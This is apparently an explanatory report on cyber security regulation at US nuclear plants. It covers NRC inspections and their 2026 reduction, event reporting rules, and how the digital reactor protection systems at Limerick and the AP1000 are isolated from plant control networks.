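A supplier can bring a security problem into a plant through equipment, software or its own staff. At Davis-Besse, the problem came in through a consultant's connection. The IAEA covers these risks in a separate publication, *Computer Security Approaches to Reduce Cyber Risks in the Nuclear Supply Chain*.

US plants apply controls at several points between the supplier and installation at the plant. For safety systems, the NRC looks at how the supplier wrote the software. Its Regulatory Guide 1.152, revised in July 2011, gives criteria for protecting the development environment against undocumented and unwanted code. The NRC says its reviewers apply parts of this guide when a licensee asks to install or modify a digital safety system. The guide does not cover the supplier of a turbine controller or a door lock.

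After the equipment leaves the factory, the plant does most of the checks. Under NEI's template, staff use tamper-evident packaging or seals for components and inspect the seals regularly. They test software updates for side effects before installing them. When they install or change an asset, they also look for unrequested connections, such as a modem that lets the vendor dial in. Purchasing contracts must include security requirements for the supplier's personnel, and the plant must screen service contractors and monitor whether they comply.

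Some vendors forbid customers to add security software to their products, or withdraw support from those who do. NEI let plants use other measures in that case, such as tighter physical protection. This is reasonable, but the plant still has a device whose internal workings it cannot fully examine.

These controls rely on a mixture of physical objects, software and people. A physical seal helps only if somebody looks at it. A digital signature is a code that shows who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since, and software can check it without human judgement. The signature cannot show whether the vendor's computers were clean when the vendor signed the file, so the plant is relying on the vendor's staff and security. A plant has less control over this route than over the others because much of the work happens at companies that the NRC does not license.

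### People with access to the equipment

The design basis threat includes help from insiders, and an insider standing at an equipment cabinet is already past every network boundary. NEI defined "insider" broadly to include anyone with permission to enter the plant unescorted and anyone who can use computers that connect to plant operating systems or hold information useful for sabotage. An engineer at company headquarters could therefore qualify without visiting the site.

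The main control is access authorisation under a separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.56. Before someone may work unescorted, the licensee investigates their background and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues then watch for worrying changes in behaviour. NEI extended these measures to people with extensive knowledge of critical digital assets or administrative control over them. When an employee leaves or changes jobs, the plant ends their access to the systems and takes back any security-related property.

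Anyone without this clearance needs an escort. NEI recognised that an escort who does not understand computers could watch a visitor do something harmful without realising it. The plant must therefore either have a way to detect unauthorised commands or assign a supervisor who knows the equipment well enough to judge what the visitor is doing.

Locked doors and badge readers limit who gets near the equipment, although the badge system is itself a computer. Guards can check tamper seals on their rounds. These measures are most useful against people who should not be in the room.

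Vetting guards against bad intentions much better than against carelessness. The engineer who caused the Hatch shutdown meant no harm, and a trustworthy technician with an infected memory stick would pass a background check. Portable media controls have to catch that mistake, but the same technician is supposed to carry them out.

NEI's template has two further safeguards against a malicious insider. It separates duties, so that no one person has every privilege on a system, and it requires a second person's authorisation for the most critical privileged functions. Software can enforce both if the device supports separate user accounts. For devices that do not, NEI accepted alternatives such as locked enclosures, logs of who entered, and assurance that everyone with access is qualified and trustworthy.

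## Putting the programmes in place and inspecting them

The cyber rule set a deadline for submitting a plan but none for carrying it out. The NRC expected every plant to finish by the end of 2017, and its inspectors took until 2021 to check them all.

### Eight milestones

NRC staff and the industry filled the gap by agreeing on eight milestones, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Cyber Security Inspection Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014). (The Office of the Inspector General is the agency's internal watchdog.) Licensees had to reach the first seven by the end of 2012. In order, they had to:

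1. set up a qualified team to assess cyber security
2. identify the plant's critical systems and critical digital assets
3. separate the higher defensive levels from the lower ones, as their plans described
4. control portable media and mobile devices
5. extend their precautions against insiders to people who work with the protected computers
6. apply security controls to the assets in the most important systems
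7. monitor those controls once they were in place

The NRC describes most of this work in *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity*, its current instructions to inspectors. Scheduling isolation and portable media controls early was sensible because one diode protects every device behind it from the network and one rule about memory sticks covers the whole plant, whereas the individual controls need an assessment for each asset.

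Until 2015 or so, the NRC inspected only the assets in the target sets that a plant's guards protect. Milestone 8, full implementation, extended the work to every critical digital asset, including those in the balance of plant. A plant could therefore have had its one-way barrier for about five years before applying the full programme to its turbine controls.

Inspections of the interim milestones began in January 2013, and the NRC had completed 21 by that December. Some licensees had misread key technical definitions, and the industry's guidance did not always match the NRC's. In a second round, inspectors checked that plants had corrected the problems. The full-implementation inspections, each with two weeks on site, started in 2017 and had reached 24 of 57 licensees by the end of March 2019.

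### How an inspection works

Since 2022 the NRC has inspected cyber security as part of its routine oversight of reactors. Two inspectors, normally from one of the NRC's regional offices, lead each visit, and a contractor advises them. The inspectors are mostly engineers who also inspect fire protection and electrical systems. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) counted 24 qualified cyber inspectors, eight of them with less than a year's experience. A typical inspection runs like this:

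1. About four months ahead, the team asks the licensee for general documents about its programme.
2. The team chooses the systems it will examine and requests details of their assets.
3. The inspectors spend five working days at the plant, about 70 hours between them. They look at equipment, interview staff and present their conclusions on the last day.
4. NRC staff from headquarters and the regions compare the draft findings with those from other plants. The inspecting region then decides which to keep and issues a report within 45 days of the inspection.

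The team examines three critical systems: one safety-related, one important to safety and one security system. To choose the first two, inspectors can use the Birnbaum value, which estimates how much the yearly chance of core damage would rise if a component failed. They treat any value above one in a million as significant. Under the procedure, they also consider boundary devices, such as diodes and firewalls. They may leave out assets that the licensee has graded as low-consequence. These include the balance of plant, so a team could finish its inspection without looking at the feedwater controls.

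The NRC grades most findings by colour. Green findings have very low significance, and the agency takes no further action once the licensee has corrected the problem. White, yellow and red findings are progressively more serious and bring extra inspections or, at worst, an order to shut down. For violations that had actual consequences, were wilful or obstructed its oversight, the NRC uses severity levels from IV (least serious) to I (most serious).

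### What the inspectors found

The NRC carried out 18 full-implementation inspections in 2018. A team at the Utilities Service Alliance, a cooperative of plant owners, analysed the findings from across the industry. The most common findings concerned assessments of scanning kiosks and how plants had implemented their security controls. Among minor findings, portable media and documentation came up most often.

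Plants rely on these kiosks to catch infected memory sticks, but a finding about a kiosk's assessment does not necessarily mean the kiosk would have missed anything. The NRC's commissioners decided in November 2004 to withhold specific information about security findings, so outsiders have little basis for judging how serious the failures in this round were.

In routine inspections between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors found 339 deficiencies involving 73 of the 147 controls in the plans. The Inspector General's auditors examined 109 initial requests for information from this period, which suggests roughly three deficiencies per inspection.

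The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 2025, when 26 cyber inspections produced 41 findings, two-thirds of all security findings at nuclear plants. The NRC did not give separate grades for the cyber findings, but 59 of the 61 security findings were in the lowest grades. The other two were violations above Severity Level IV, and the public version of the report does not identify their subjects. At least 39 of the 41 cyber findings must therefore have been of very low significance.

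The number of findings has been falling, and the NRC expects it to keep falling as the programmes mature. But since July 2025 inspectors have examined only the minimum number of samples, and the NRC attributed part of that year's fall in security findings to its change in approach. The lower count is therefore only weak evidence of better security.

Some licensees blamed many of the findings on unclear guidance and on inspectors who interpreted the same control differently. The auditors saw such a disagreement at Beaver Valley, a plant in Pennsylvania, and recommended that the NRC explain how it evaluates controls. The NRC's staff agreed only in part. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program*, a web page that tracks the recommendations, they replied in July 2026 that they had deliberately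 left out detailed criteria to give plants flexibility. The staff plan to review whether inspections are consistent after 18 months of the new cycle.

### Checking compliance and testing performance

An inspector can check compliance by confirming that a firewall exists, that its settings match the licensee's plan and that the records have been filled in. A performance test would involve trying to get through the firewall. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) concluded that inspections generally gave reasonable assurance of adequate protection, but were "largely programmatic and compliance based". Inspectors examined the settings of boundary devices and sometimes their logs, but did not routinely review every device's logs.

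The auditors also found the inspections hard to sustain. Of the 18 inspections in 2018, two-thirds took longer than the NRC had estimated and the rest took less time. The auditors recommended performance measures, such as testing and log analysis, that plants could use to show that their programmes kept working.

Testing a live control network is risky because tools designed for office networks can disrupt industrial equipment. The pump controllers at Browns Ferry, for example, froze under heavy traffic. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal computer security guidance, therefore recommends testing in a laboratory or on a replica, or collecting information passively from the real system.

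The NRC's procedure now includes an optional test of this kind. The licensee stages a realistic attack on a virtual copy of its network, and NRC inspectors observe it at least 120 days before their main visit. If they judge the test adequate, the whole inspection takes about 45 hours instead of 70. The Inspector General closed the recommendation on performance measures in September 2021 (*Status of Recommendations*, 2021), although the test is still optional.

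In the 2026 audit, the Inspector General called the inspection programme "fundamentally robust and adaptive to emerging cyber threats". The auditors defined a robust programme as one with qualified inspectors, efficient processes and enough resources, but did not assess whether a plant could withstand an attack. Most of their nine recommendations concerned guidance, training and how staff record their hours.

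### Reporting cyber events

Between inspections, the NRC relies on licensees to report trouble. It adopted a separate regulation for this, 10 CFR 73.77, in *Cyber Security Event Notifications* (2015), a final rule of 2 November. The time limit depends on the event:

| Time limit | What the licensee must do | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hour | Notify the NRC | An attack harmed a safety, security or emergency preparedness function |
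| Four hours | Notify the NRC | An attack could have caused such harm, somebody with access to the systems carried out or may have carried out an attack, or the licensee told another government agency about a cyber event |
| Eight hours | Notify the NRC | Information suggests that somebody is gathering intelligence for an attack or planning one |
| 24 hours | Record it in the plant's own system for correcting problems | The licensee found a weakness or failure in its cyber programme |

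The time limits start when the licensee discovers the event or receives the information. After the more serious notifications, the licensee must also send a written report within 60 days. The rewrite proposed in 2026 would change parts of this regulation.

In its guide to the regulation, *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* (2023), the NRC encourages licensees to report first and withdraw the report later if it proves unnecessary. Prompt reports let the agency warn other plants and pass information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. If a worm disabled a display like the one at Davis-Besse, the plant would now probably have to notify the NRC within an hour, provided it relies on the display for a safety or emergency function.

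These deadlines apply only to attacks that someone has noticed, so a US plant would not report an infection like the one at Gundremmingen until somebody found it.

### Fewer inspections and a reorganised agency

In January 2025 the industry asked the NRC to change its cyber inspections "to reflect the maturity of licensee programs". NEI's *Physical and Cyber Security Input on Section 507 of the ADVANCE Act* (2025) proposed changes to their frequency, length and team size, and fewer requests for documents. (The ADVANCE Act is a 2024 law that told the NRC to work more efficiently.) In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the agency to reduce unnecessary regulatory burdens. The inspection programme changed as follows:

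| | 2022–2025 | From 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits to each plant | Every two years | Every three years |
| Inspections a year | 27 | 19 |
| Team | Two NRC inspectors and two contractors | Two NRC inspectors and one contractor |

If everyone on a team stays for the full week, the change cuts time on site by nearly half, from 108 person-weeks a year to 57. The commissioners approved the three-year interval in early April 2026 as part of a wider overhaul of security inspections. In its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, the NRC said the overhaul kept the goals of security inspection while using about half the resources.

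The NRC's cyber staff gave a similar explanation in a presentation, *Cybersecurity Enhancements*, saying they wanted to match resources to safety significance and use lessons from earlier inspections. They also planned inspections before and after fuel loading at restarting plants. For the longer term, they warned that remote access and autonomous operation could jeopardise an architecture that depends on a guarded perimeter.

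The agency also abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which had run the cyber programme. Most of the office's work outside inspection went to the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, and inspection went to a new office under a Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector. On 15 June 2026 the Cyber Security Branch became the Physical and Cyber Security Licensing Branch. By mid-October the reorganisation was about 100 days old, and the commissioners met staff in Texas to assess it (*NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization*, Nuclear News, 2026).

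The office was created after the September 2001 attacks. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called its abolition, together with the proposed rewrite of the security rules, a return to "dangerous complacency about terrorism threats" in the group's press release on the proposal, *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026).

Losing contractors is a more concrete concern than moving inspectors to a different office, which does not by itself make them less competent. In 2019 the auditors found that the NRC had no full-time staff with technical expertise comparable to the contractors' to assist its inspection teams. The agency now expects cuts to the contractors' budget in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and has told the Inspector General that these will restrict training.

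### What an inspection can show about isolation

The NRC and the industry can reasonably argue that the programmes are mature. NRC staff have completed three cycles of inspection at every site, and nearly all the findings in 2025 were of very low significance. Inspectors told the auditors that most programmes had not changed significantly since 2021. The Union of Concerned Scientists, often a critic, had written earlier that the industry did not need to rush to add new protections after reports of hacking and only had to maintain the required ones.

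This case is strongest for data diodes and air gaps, which work the same way three years after a visit unless somebody changes the equipment. A firewall can become inadequate in that time without anyone touching it. Mistakes also happen in mature programmes when equipment changes, as with the untested network switch at Hatch 1.

Inspectors find it much harder to confirm that no other path exists. Suppose one of a plant's 30 critical systems has an undocumented connection. A team that chose three systems at random would have a 10% chance of including that system. Over 12 years, the chance of including it at least once would be 47% with a visit every two years and 34% with a visit every three. Real teams favour the most important systems, so they are more likely to examine the reactor protection system than a workshop screen. Even if they examine the system with the undocumented connection,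 they might miss it.

Plants must look for such connections themselves, and inspectors check that they do. The public cannot judge how well this works because the NRC withholds the details. Inspectors normally delete a licensee's documents after issuing their report, which limits what an intruder could steal from the NRC but means that a new team has to request much of the same material again.

The NRC tests physical security much more directly. Every three years a mock attack force tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment at each plant to damage the core or the spent fuel. In 2025 the agency ran 33 such exercises, including some at a fuel facility, and judged the defence ineffective in two. A review of documents might not have revealed either failure. The routine cyber inspection does not require a comparable exercise.

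The optional test on a virtual copy of the network could reveal a badly configured firewall or staff who miss an alarm. But the licensee builds the copy from the connections it knows about, so it would not include a forgotten modem.

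## Digital reactor protection systems and their separation

An intruder who found a forgotten modem could reach the network that runs a plant's turbine and pumps. A second barrier separates that network from the reactor protection system. Its origins in safety engineering predate the cyber rule by decades. Its designers were concerned mostly with equipment failures and wanted to ensure that no single fault could prevent a reactor from shutting down, but much of what they required also hinders attackers.

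### Redundancy, independence and separation

The main requirement is 10 CFR 50.55a(h), which makes certain standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) binding on plants. According to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Audits Alongside a Digital Instrumentation and Controls Licensing Review*, a plant with a construction permit from between January 1971 and May 1999 must meet either an early version of IEEE 279 or the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, which replaced it. These standards ask for much the same things:

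- enough redundant channels that the reactor still trips after any single failure
- independence between channels, so that a fire, a short circuit or bad data in one cannot disable another
- separation from control systems, so that a fault in the feedwater controls, for example, cannot also disable the equipment that has to respond to it

The NRC's general design criteria allow control and protection systems to share a sensor, but if that sensor fails, the remaining system must still meet all protection system requirements.

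Analogue channels are fairly easy to keep apart because they exchange little more than on and off signals. Digital channels exchange messages, and the receiving computer has to run software to read them. The NRC deals with this in its staff guidance on digital communications, DI&C-ISG-04. The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), the safety evaluation behind its approval of the Limerick retrofit, applies several positions from that guidance. They refer to a "division", meaning a set of voting logic and outputs that can act alone:

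- A channel should not depend on anything outside its own division to do its job.
- It should not accept messages from outside unless they support or improve the safety function.
- Nobody should be able to alter a division's software while the division is in operation.

Voting does not fit neatly with these positions, because a division that counts votes needs to hear from the other channels.

### Two-out-of-four voting

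At Limerick, each of the four channels compares its sensor readings with fixed limits and sends the results to the voting logic in all four divisions. The Westinghouse design requires two of four channels to agree, a common rule in protection systems.

Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real problem and that the channels fail independently. The reactor then fails to trip only if three or four channels miss the problem. The chance of this is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about four in a million.

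Technicians sometimes have to take a channel out of service. They can bypass it, which removes its vote, or trip it, which leaves a permanent vote to shut down:

| State of the channels | Votes still needed | Chance of missing a real problem | Effect of one false trip signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four working | Two of four | 4 in a million | None |
| One bypassed | Two of three | 300 in a million | None |
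| One tripped | One of three | 1 in a million | Reactor shuts down |

Bypassing a channel makes a missed trip about 75 times more likely. Tripping the channel instead makes a missed trip less likely, but a single false reading will then shut the reactor down.

The voting logic in a digital reactor protection system must respond to a broken data link without waiting for a person to decide what to do. If it waited for the missing message, a cut fibre could delay a shutdown. If it treated the missing message as a sign of normal conditions, an attacker could disable the protection system by cutting links. Limerick's design avoids both problems by duplicating every link and counting a vote to trip if both copies fail. A separate part of each processor handles messages, so the part running the safety program does not have to wait for them. If a voting processor hangs, a watchdog timer produces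 a trip signal.

Under a two-of-four rule, an attacker who cut the links from two channels would therefore shut the reactor down. The NRC accepted a different default for emergency cooling and isolation, where the logic goes to a predefined "conservative state", presumably because starting those systems at the wrong moment can disturb the plant.

### The same software error in every channel

The figure of four in a million holds only if the channels fail independently. If all four processors run the same program, an error in it can make them fail together under particular conditions, which the NRC calls a common-cause failure. If one in every 100 of a channel's failures came from such a shared error, all four would fail together once in 10,000 demands, about 25 times as often as independent failures would make the vote fail. Adding a fifth channel with the same program would hardly help,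 because it would contain the same error.

The remedy is diversity, meaning a second way to do the job that does not rely on the same software. In July 1993 the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy with four points:

1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough defence in depth and diversity to cope with a common-cause failure.
2. It analyses each such failure together with the accidents in the plant's safety analysis, using realistic assumptions.
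3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a diverse means of performing that function or a different one that gives the same protection. This can be non-safety equipment of sufficient quality.
4. The control room needs independent displays and controls, so that operators can start the critical safety functions by hand.

A review committee later concluded that the NRC was right to treat common-cause software failures as credible and should continue to do so, according to an account from the American Nuclear Society. But the committee also told the agency to keep revisiting how it judges whether a design has enough diversity.

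In 2022 the NRC's staff proposed letting applicants use risk estimates to justify their level of protection, and in some cases provide no diverse automatic actuation (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The commissioners approved this with edits on 25 May 2023. In the NRC's *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs*, the staff had described the change as adding a second path beside the existing one, so anything acceptable under the old policy would still be acceptable.

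The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires the assessment to be in proportion to the system's risk significance and allows the applicant to use realistic analysis, risk estimates or both. The NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023) records that the commissioners also wanted the policy to apply whichever licensing route an applicant chooses. They kept the point about manual controls in the control room, but an applicant may propose another approach if its design is comparably safe.

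Risk estimates suit accidental errors better than attacks. An engineer can argue that an untested combination of pressure and temperature is very unlikely to coincide with a pipe break, but an attacker who had planted malicious code in the shared software could time its failure to coincide with one. The NRC does not let licensees consider the likelihood of a cyber event under the cyber rule, but a licensee could now use the likelihood of a software failure to argue against a diverse automatic backup. That backup would be one of the few defences left if the shared software were malicious. If the NRC accepts the argument, the plant's manual controls matter more.

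### Oconee, Vogtle and Limerick

| Plant | Protection system | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oconee 1, 2 and 3, South Carolina | Digital replacement for analogue equipment | Installed between 2011 and 2013 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | Digital from the start | In commercial operation since July 2023 and April 2024 |
| Limerick 1 and 2, Pennsylvania | One digital system in place of several analogue ones | Approved in January 2026, with installation during refuelling outages |

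In January 2010 the NRC approved Duke Energy's digital upgrade at Oconee, which replaced both the reactor protection system and the logic that starts the emergency safety equipment. That makes it hard to accept World Nuclear News' description of Limerick as the first large-scale upgrade to a digital safety system at an operating US plant. Limerick does combine more functions in one system. Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026) lists five sets of analogue equipment that the new system replaces. They control reactor shutdown, isolation of the reactor's steam supply, emergency core cooling, a separate steam-driven cooling system, and the recirculation pump trip.

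Few owners had followed Oconee's example. *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) attributes this to the perceived regulatory and financial risk of being the first to put a highly critical protection system through the NRC's newer, streamlined review. In August 2021 the NRC used this process to approve a narrower upgrade at Waterford 3 in Louisiana, to the computers that calculate how close the core is to its limits. The US Department of Energy supported the Limerick project, which will cost its owner $167 million, according to Constellation (2026).

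The NRC approved Limerick's digital system on the condition that Constellation finish testing critical components against earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference before Unit 1 restarts from its first installation outage. In July 2026 the company tied a further licence change to the refuelling outage in which each unit receives the system. Until that outage, each unit relies on its analogue equipment.

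Vogtle 3 and 4 are Westinghouse AP1000 reactors. *AP1000 I&C Data Communication and Manual Control of Safety Systems and Components* (Crew, 2011) describes how the AP1000's protection system connects to the rest of the plant. The version of the design the NRC had certified used two-way gateways between the protection system and the control network. Westinghouse proposed replacing them with one-way gateways, one for each of the four divisions.

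### The boundary at Limerick

Each division at Limerick has a maintenance and test panel, a computer that technicians use to check the system. The panel sends readings over a single transmit-only fibre to Ovation, the commercial control system that runs the rest of the plant. The data feeds alarms, displays and records in the control room. The operators' safety displays also send their cyber security logs over one-way fibre. These links work like the data diodes at the edge of the plant's defensive levels.

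To change a trip limit, technicians take the channel out of service and turn a keyswitch on the panel. Loading new software takes more steps:

1. Technicians take the part of the system they are working on out of service.
2. They turn a separate keyswitch that enables software loading.
3. They connect a serial cable from the panel to the processor.
4. They load the software and remove the cable before returning the equipment to service.

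The cable is never connected while the processor is performing its safety function. Each panel can change only its own division, so a mistake at one cabinet does not change the others. But technicians would normally load the same approved program in all four divisions. If the supplier's copy were malicious, they would bring it across the boundary even while following the procedure and using the right key.

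Because the system automatically checks its own programs for corruption, the NRC let Constellation drop many manual tests. Manual tests remain for input and output modules that the automatic checks do not cover. Relying on the automatic checks is reasonable for hardware that wears out, but a corrupted program might report that it is healthy.

Three signals travel into the division. The simplest is a time signal, which goes to the maintenance panel so that all the logs agree. The processors do not use it to schedule their safety programs. It still deserves attention in a security review because someone outside the division could use it to send data to the panel, although an attacker who corrupted the panel would need a person to turn the key and connect the cable.

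The other two go to the component interface modules, electronic units that each control one pump or valve. A module can receive commands from three sources:

| Source | Priority | Connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diverse protection system, outside the safety class | Highest | Electrical contact, either open or closed |
| Protection system | Above ordinary control | One-way link from the protection logic, then an internal data bus |
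| Ovation control system | Lowest, and off until the protection system enables it | Two-way fibre network |

When the protection system starts a pump, the module blocks commands from the control system until somebody resets the safety function. It does this with a fixed logic circuit, not a program that an operator can edit. The modules in the AP1000 work in a similar way. Crew explains that the two-way network there ends at a communication circuit, which passes only simple on and off signals to the part of the module that sets the priorities.

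The control system can therefore still reach safety equipment, but through a guarded path. A flaw in the module's logic could weaken that protection, although the module accepts very few commands and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than an ordinary computer.

Wires run from the voting logic to relays that operate the valves driving the control rods into the core, without passing through these modules. Each division also has a manual shutdown button in the control room, wired to the same relays, so pressing the buttons bypasses the voting software.

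### Cyber security in the design review

The NRC reviews a new protection system for safety before approving the change to the plant's licence. Until recently, its cyber staff evaluated the system only after the plant had installed it. Lee and colleagues attribute this division to the cyber rule's placement in the regulations with the requirements for physical protection rather than those for reactor design.

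The safety and cyber security reviews were once closer. In 2006 the NRC added cyber security guidance to Regulatory Guide 1.152. After the cyber rule and Regulatory Guide 5.71 appeared, licensees had two overlapping guides, so in 2011 the agency removed the cyber provisions from Regulatory Guide 1.152. Safety reviewers still look for unwanted code and check that connected systems or accidental access cannot make the finished system unreliable. Lee and colleagues point out that these problems do not necessarily involve a malicious person.

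The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent technical advisers, recommended coordinated reviews in April 2011. In 2018 the agency told its safety reviewers to refer cyber concerns to the cyber staff, and in 2021 it issued an inspection procedure for major digital modifications that includes cyber security. Lee and colleagues still found that the staff had little experience evaluating such upgrades. The 2026 reorganisation might help, because it moved most of the cyber staff's work outside inspection into the office that reviews designs.

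A plant that considers cyber security only after the design is complete may have to attach extra devices, rely on more procedures, or redesign the system and apply to the NRC again. Lee and colleagues recommend "security by design", in which the licensee writes security requirements into the specification before choosing a supplier. NRC auditors could then check these requirements alongside the safety review. For example, specifying a transmit-only link at the start costs much less than removing a two-way link from a finished system.

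Licensees' main tool is the security impact analysis, which their cyber security plans already require before any change to a critical digital asset. A team describes the change and everything the asset connects to, looks for vulnerabilities the change would introduce, and assesses the risk. The team repeats the analysis as the design develops, because the supplier may not build exactly what the licensee first proposed.

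The licensee can also use the analysis to tell whether it needs the NRC's permission on security grounds. Most digital upgrades are design changes that an approved cyber security plan allows. If the upgrade weakened a protection shared by many assets, such as the data diode or the wireless ban, the licensee would have to ask the NRC to amend the plan. At Limerick, the licence pages issued with the 2026 approval still refer to the cyber security plan from earlier amendments. The NRC published Lee and colleagues' recommendations as a research letter, which does not set policy, so a licensee can still leave much of this work until late in the project.

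### What control of the plant network would allow

Suppose an attacker had full control of the non-safety network at a plant built like Limerick or Vogtle. At a plant that follows the NRC's guide, the attacker would already have got past the data diodes. The attacker still could not:

- send anything to the protection system over its outgoing fibres
- load software or change a trip limit without somebody at the cabinet
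- cancel an automatic shutdown or disable the manual shutdown buttons
- hold a pump off or a valve shut against an active safety command

The AP1000's designers also put some valves out of the control network's reach, including valves that an explosive charge opens permanently. Only the protection system and the separate diverse system can operate these valves, because a wrong command could open the reactor's coolant boundary or be impossible to reverse from the control room.

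The attacker could still tamper with the feedwater or turbine controls, which would probably shut the reactor down, as faulty network equipment did at Hatch 1. Alarms and ordinary displays could show false readings, and operators would have to notice that these disagreed with the safety displays. The attacker could also move some standby pumps and valves out of position, although a safety signal would normally move them back.

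When operators of an AP1000 reset the safety signal after a shutdown, the cooling pumps and valves stay where the safety system put them, but the control system can then move some of them again. An attacker who controlled that system could wait for the reset and undo part of the emergency lineup. Operators could restart the safety function, which would again take priority, but they would first have to realise what was happening.

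The AP1000 and Limerick designs differ most in their automatic backup. In the AP1000, the diverse actuation system is separate from both the protection system and the control system, and its only links to the control system are contacts that indicate what it has done. Its manual switches can operate equipment by their own route, for example through separate igniters on the explosive valves. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) states that Limerick's diverse protection system runs on Ovation. That system also shares sensors with the protection system. Unless Constellation isolates the diverse system's controllers from the rest of the network, an attacker on that network could switch off the backup or use its high-priority contacts to start safety equipment unnecessarily.

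Losing the backup system would not matter while the main protection system worked. An attack on both would require malicious code in the protection software and control of the plant network. Operators could still shut down the reactor with hardwired buttons, but cooling the core afterwards would be harder because they would have to start pumps and open valves without either computer system.

An attacker who could only shut the reactor down would still add some risk. Suppose a plant normally needs its emergency feedwater once every two years, and the system fails once in 10,000 attempts. Five forced shutdowns in a year that each cut off the normal feedwater would raise the expected failure rate from one in 20,000 years to one in 2,000 years, before counting any further sabotage.

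## Rules for new reactors and the rewrite proposed in 2026

Operators at the plants described so far run the reactor from an on-site control room, so nobody off-site needs to send it commands. In 2026 the NRC adopted or proposed several rules for reactors that might work differently. Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors that became final in March, has its own cyber rule, 10 CFR 73.110. The proposed Part 57, for microreactors, would open the way to remote operation. In June the agency also proposed to rewrite 10 CFR 73.54, which covers the existing fleet, and to let new conventional plants use 10 CFR 73.110 instead.

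### Protecting what could cause a large release

Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026. It is optional, so developers can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52 (law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*). Nobody could apply under Part 53 before that date, so almost certainly no plant operates under 10 CFR 73.110 yet.

Under 10 CFR 73.54, a licensee starts from functions and protects any digital system associated with safety, security or emergency preparedness. Under 10 CFR 73.110, it starts from harm. The text in force, in the online eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires protection against cyber attacks that could cause either of two consequences:

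- harm to a safety, security or emergency preparedness function, where a digital asset performing that function prevents a release of radioactive material that would exceed the offsite dose limits in 10 CFR 53.210
- harm to a security function that a digital asset performs and that the plant needs to meet its physical security requirements

The rewrite proposed in June would also name support systems whose compromise would harm one of these functions. For conventional plants, the equivalent dose limit is 25 rem (0.25 sieverts) over two hours to a person at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area.

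Suppose a small reactor's worst accident would give that person 2 rem if the building's isolation valves close and 60 rem if they stay open. The valves' digital controls prevent a release above the limit, so the plant must protect them. If a tougher fuel cut the dose with the valves open to 10 rem, the dose test would no longer require the plant to protect the controls, although an attacker could open the valves just as easily. The feedwater controller described earlier is a critical digital asset at an existing plant because tampering with it could trip the reactor, but at the small reactor it would be one only if losing feedwater could lead to a release above the limit.

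A licensee using 10 CFR 73.110 has to analyse the consequences of cyber attacks, and the result depends heavily on what the analyst assumes an attacker can do. The doses in an ordinary accident study may reflect one initial fault and a few further failures. For the cyber analysis, the licensee should assume that an attacker can disable several systems together.

The word "prevent" is also open to interpretation. If a reactor has both a digital shutdown system and a mechanism that stops the reaction by itself when the fuel gets too hot, a licensee could argue that the digital system does not prevent the release, because the other mechanism would do so anyway. Under NEI's sorting guide for existing plants, licensees cannot use redundancy to reduce protection in this way. The argument is stronger if the redundancy comes from a mechanism that no command can affect than if it comes from a second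 computer.

Once a licensee has identified its assets, it can match the strength of each control to the asset's significance for safety and security. Existing plants can do something similar under NEI's guidance, but for Part 53 plants the approach is written into the regulation.

10 CFR 73.110 is stricter than the older rule, 10 CFR 73.54, in one respect. It requires the cyber security plan to include the consequence analysis, so the NRC receives the analysis with the plan. Under 10 CFR 73.54, the site-specific analysis can stay at the plant for inspectors to examine later. The stricter requirement makes sense because a mistake in the consequence analysis could remove most of a plant's computers from the programme at once.

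The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 5.96, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, to accompany the new rule. Like 10 CFR 73.54, the rule itself does not mention data diodes or air gaps. A plant with few qualifying assets could therefore connect its other equipment to outside networks, as long as this gave an attacker no way to cause either consequence.

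Public safety at such a plant would depend less on keeping commands out and more on the reactor being unable to release much radioactive material, whatever commands it received. This protection can be very strong, because a cyberattack cannot cause a meltdown if the fuel cannot melt. But an attacker could still wreck expensive equipment, and the public would be relying on a safety calculation that is much harder to check than whether a cabinet contains a data diode.

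### Microreactors and one operator for many sites

The NRC published the proposed Part 57 on 1 May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), which expects the rule to shorten licensing to six to 12 months. The NRC describes Part 57 as a framework for microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks, including reactors that companies want to deploy in large numbers.

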